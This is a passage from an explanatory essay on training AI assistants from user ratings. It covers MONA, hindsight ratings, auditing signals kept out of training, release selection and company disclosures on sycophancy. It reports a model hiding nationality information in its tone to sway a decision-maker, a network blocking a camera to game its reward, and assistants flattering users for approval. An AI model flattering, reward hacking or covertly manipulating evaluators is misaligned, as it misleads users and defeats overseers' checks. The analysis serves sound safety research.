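Training on thumbs ratings for single replies is already short-sighted, so MONA differs from it in who judges the reply and how. A user rates reply A highly because praise for the café is pleasant to read. A MONA overseer isn't the one being praised, and has to estimate whether the reply will help. If the overseer has the café's figures, A should score badly.

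If the overseer sees only the reply, A may score well because it leaves out the weak figures. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with MONA still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results. They say that MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single reply, and that developers should combine it with other methods for that problem. It would help across many conversations. For example, a coach who lowers a user's ambitions this week would gain nothing from her easier successes next month, unless the overseer also mistook lower ambitions for progress.

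The loan experiment gives a reason to be cautious about improving the overseer's forecast by showing it what actually happened. In one version, the researchers scored each summary by the result a fixed copy of the decision-maker got from it, instead of by the overseer's judgement. The model again learned to hide information about nationality in its tone, because this improved the result.

Farquhar and colleagues use this to argue against the hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues, at least for future systems whose strategies people can't follow. The two methods address different failures. Hindsight ratings expose a false claim about a television that an uninformed overseer might believe, but they also reward any step that leads to a good-looking result, including one that manipulates how people measure the result. For product advice, the evidence for hindsight ratings is better, since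 people tested them with a chatbot, while MONA's experiments involved no users.

Almost by definition, MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training, and it can't easily learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts during a 2016 match and turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead, because developers could probably still notice and correct reward hacking.

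Task performance may suffer more when the overseer is itself a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in the camera task. In data released by the original team, a neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect overseer, it never blocked the camera and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then trained simple models to act as the overseer. In the best run, the network never blocked the camera but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

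That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million. Heath notes that a system that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the result doesn't show that a learned overseer keeps training safe. Longer training might produce a useful system or bring back the camera-blocking.

### Keeping a signal out of training

A developer can also use a signal only to check a finished model. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so approval ratings are useful for finding failures. Staff can read the conversations that got a thumbs-down and fix the cause without rewarding the model for thumbs-ups. They would also need to read some highly rated conversations, because a user who is happy with a false belief won't complain.

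A developer can use outcomes to audit a new version by giving it to a random half of users and comparing the two groups' savings or symptoms some months later. Developers can also use endorsement interviews to test samples of replies, as the previous section described.

These signals are worth keeping separate because a model can learn to pass a test it trains on without giving better advice. Suppose one in four candidate versions of an assistant is good, meaning it gives advice that users would endorse on reflection. A check passes 90% of the good versions and 20% of the bad ones. If the developer trains without the check and then applies it, a version that passes has a 60% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains on the check until every version passes, and the bad versions learn only to pass it, the chance stays at 25%.

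But keeping the signal out of training also means the model can't learn from it. In the example, the developer would have to train 2.7 versions on average to find one that passes. If training on the check improved the advice so that 70% of versions were good, it would be better to train on it, even though the developer could no longer learn anything from a pass. Whether to train on the check depends on how easily a model can pass without improving. Saying goodbye to earn a heart is much easier than becoming a better adviser, so hearts are a poor choice for training and somewhat better for checking.

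### Choosing a release by its ratings

A metric kept out of the reward can still shape an assistant if the company uses it to choose releases, though much more weakly than training on it would (see the section on outcomes). Suppose candidate versions vary in helpfulness and flattery, independently and by the same amount, and users' ratings reflect the sum of the two. Picking the best-rated of five candidates then raises each quality by 0.82 standard deviations on average. If the company builds each new set of candidates from the last winner, both qualities rise by about 4 standard deviations after five rounds.

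Repeated selection is realistic. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT a year earlier. It often tests many small training changes separately before combining them. Approval was both a training signal for the sycophantic update and a factor in the decision to launch it.

A company can weaken this selection further by setting a minimum rating instead of ranking versions by their ratings. In the example, accepting any version with above-average ratings raises flattery by 0.56 standard deviations instead of 0.82. The company can also overrule the ratings based on a different kind of evidence, as OpenAI promised to do after withdrawing the sycophantic update.

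Retraining after a failed check also brings back some of the incentive. If an audit shows that a version flatters too much, and the developer changes the training and repeats the same audit, a version may eventually pass because the developer has fitted it to that audit. Each round therefore needs new users, as with the interviews in the previous section.

### What companies have disclosed

In April 2025, OpenAI said it intended to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour and planned to offer a choice of default personalities. In May, it added that it planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. It also disclosed that it had mostly used its tests for deception and made-up information to track progress, and that they had seldom blocked a launch directly.

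In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The post doesn't define the measure, give results or specify whether the measure affects training or launch decisions. It is more than a year old, so it may not describe how the company trains its current models.

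The post also describes more concrete steps. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions that day. More than 90 physicians had helped write criteria for judging complex conversations. The company was also preparing a change so that ChatGPT would help people weigh decisions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of answering for them. The post doesn't report whether any of these steps left users better off.

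OpenAI also wrote that it cares less about how long people use ChatGPT than about whether they finish what they came to do. It does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return for other reasons, since some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the AI more while liking it less.

Other companies have published more measurements, though of different things.

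| Company | Stated aim or proposal | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Measure long-term usefulness, and let behaviour problems block launches | None in the 2025 statements on long-term usefulness |
| Meta | Reward hearts only when a reply is already helpful | How two weights on hearts changed hearts, helpfulness scores and safety |
| Anthropic | Accept only reliance that users would endorse on reflection | How thumbs ratings varied with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions |
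| Cursor | Train its coding model on live users' reactions | Changes in surviving edits and dissatisfied follow-up messages |

Meta's comparison is the most informative about training, but none of these results comes from asking users months later whether they stand by the help they received.
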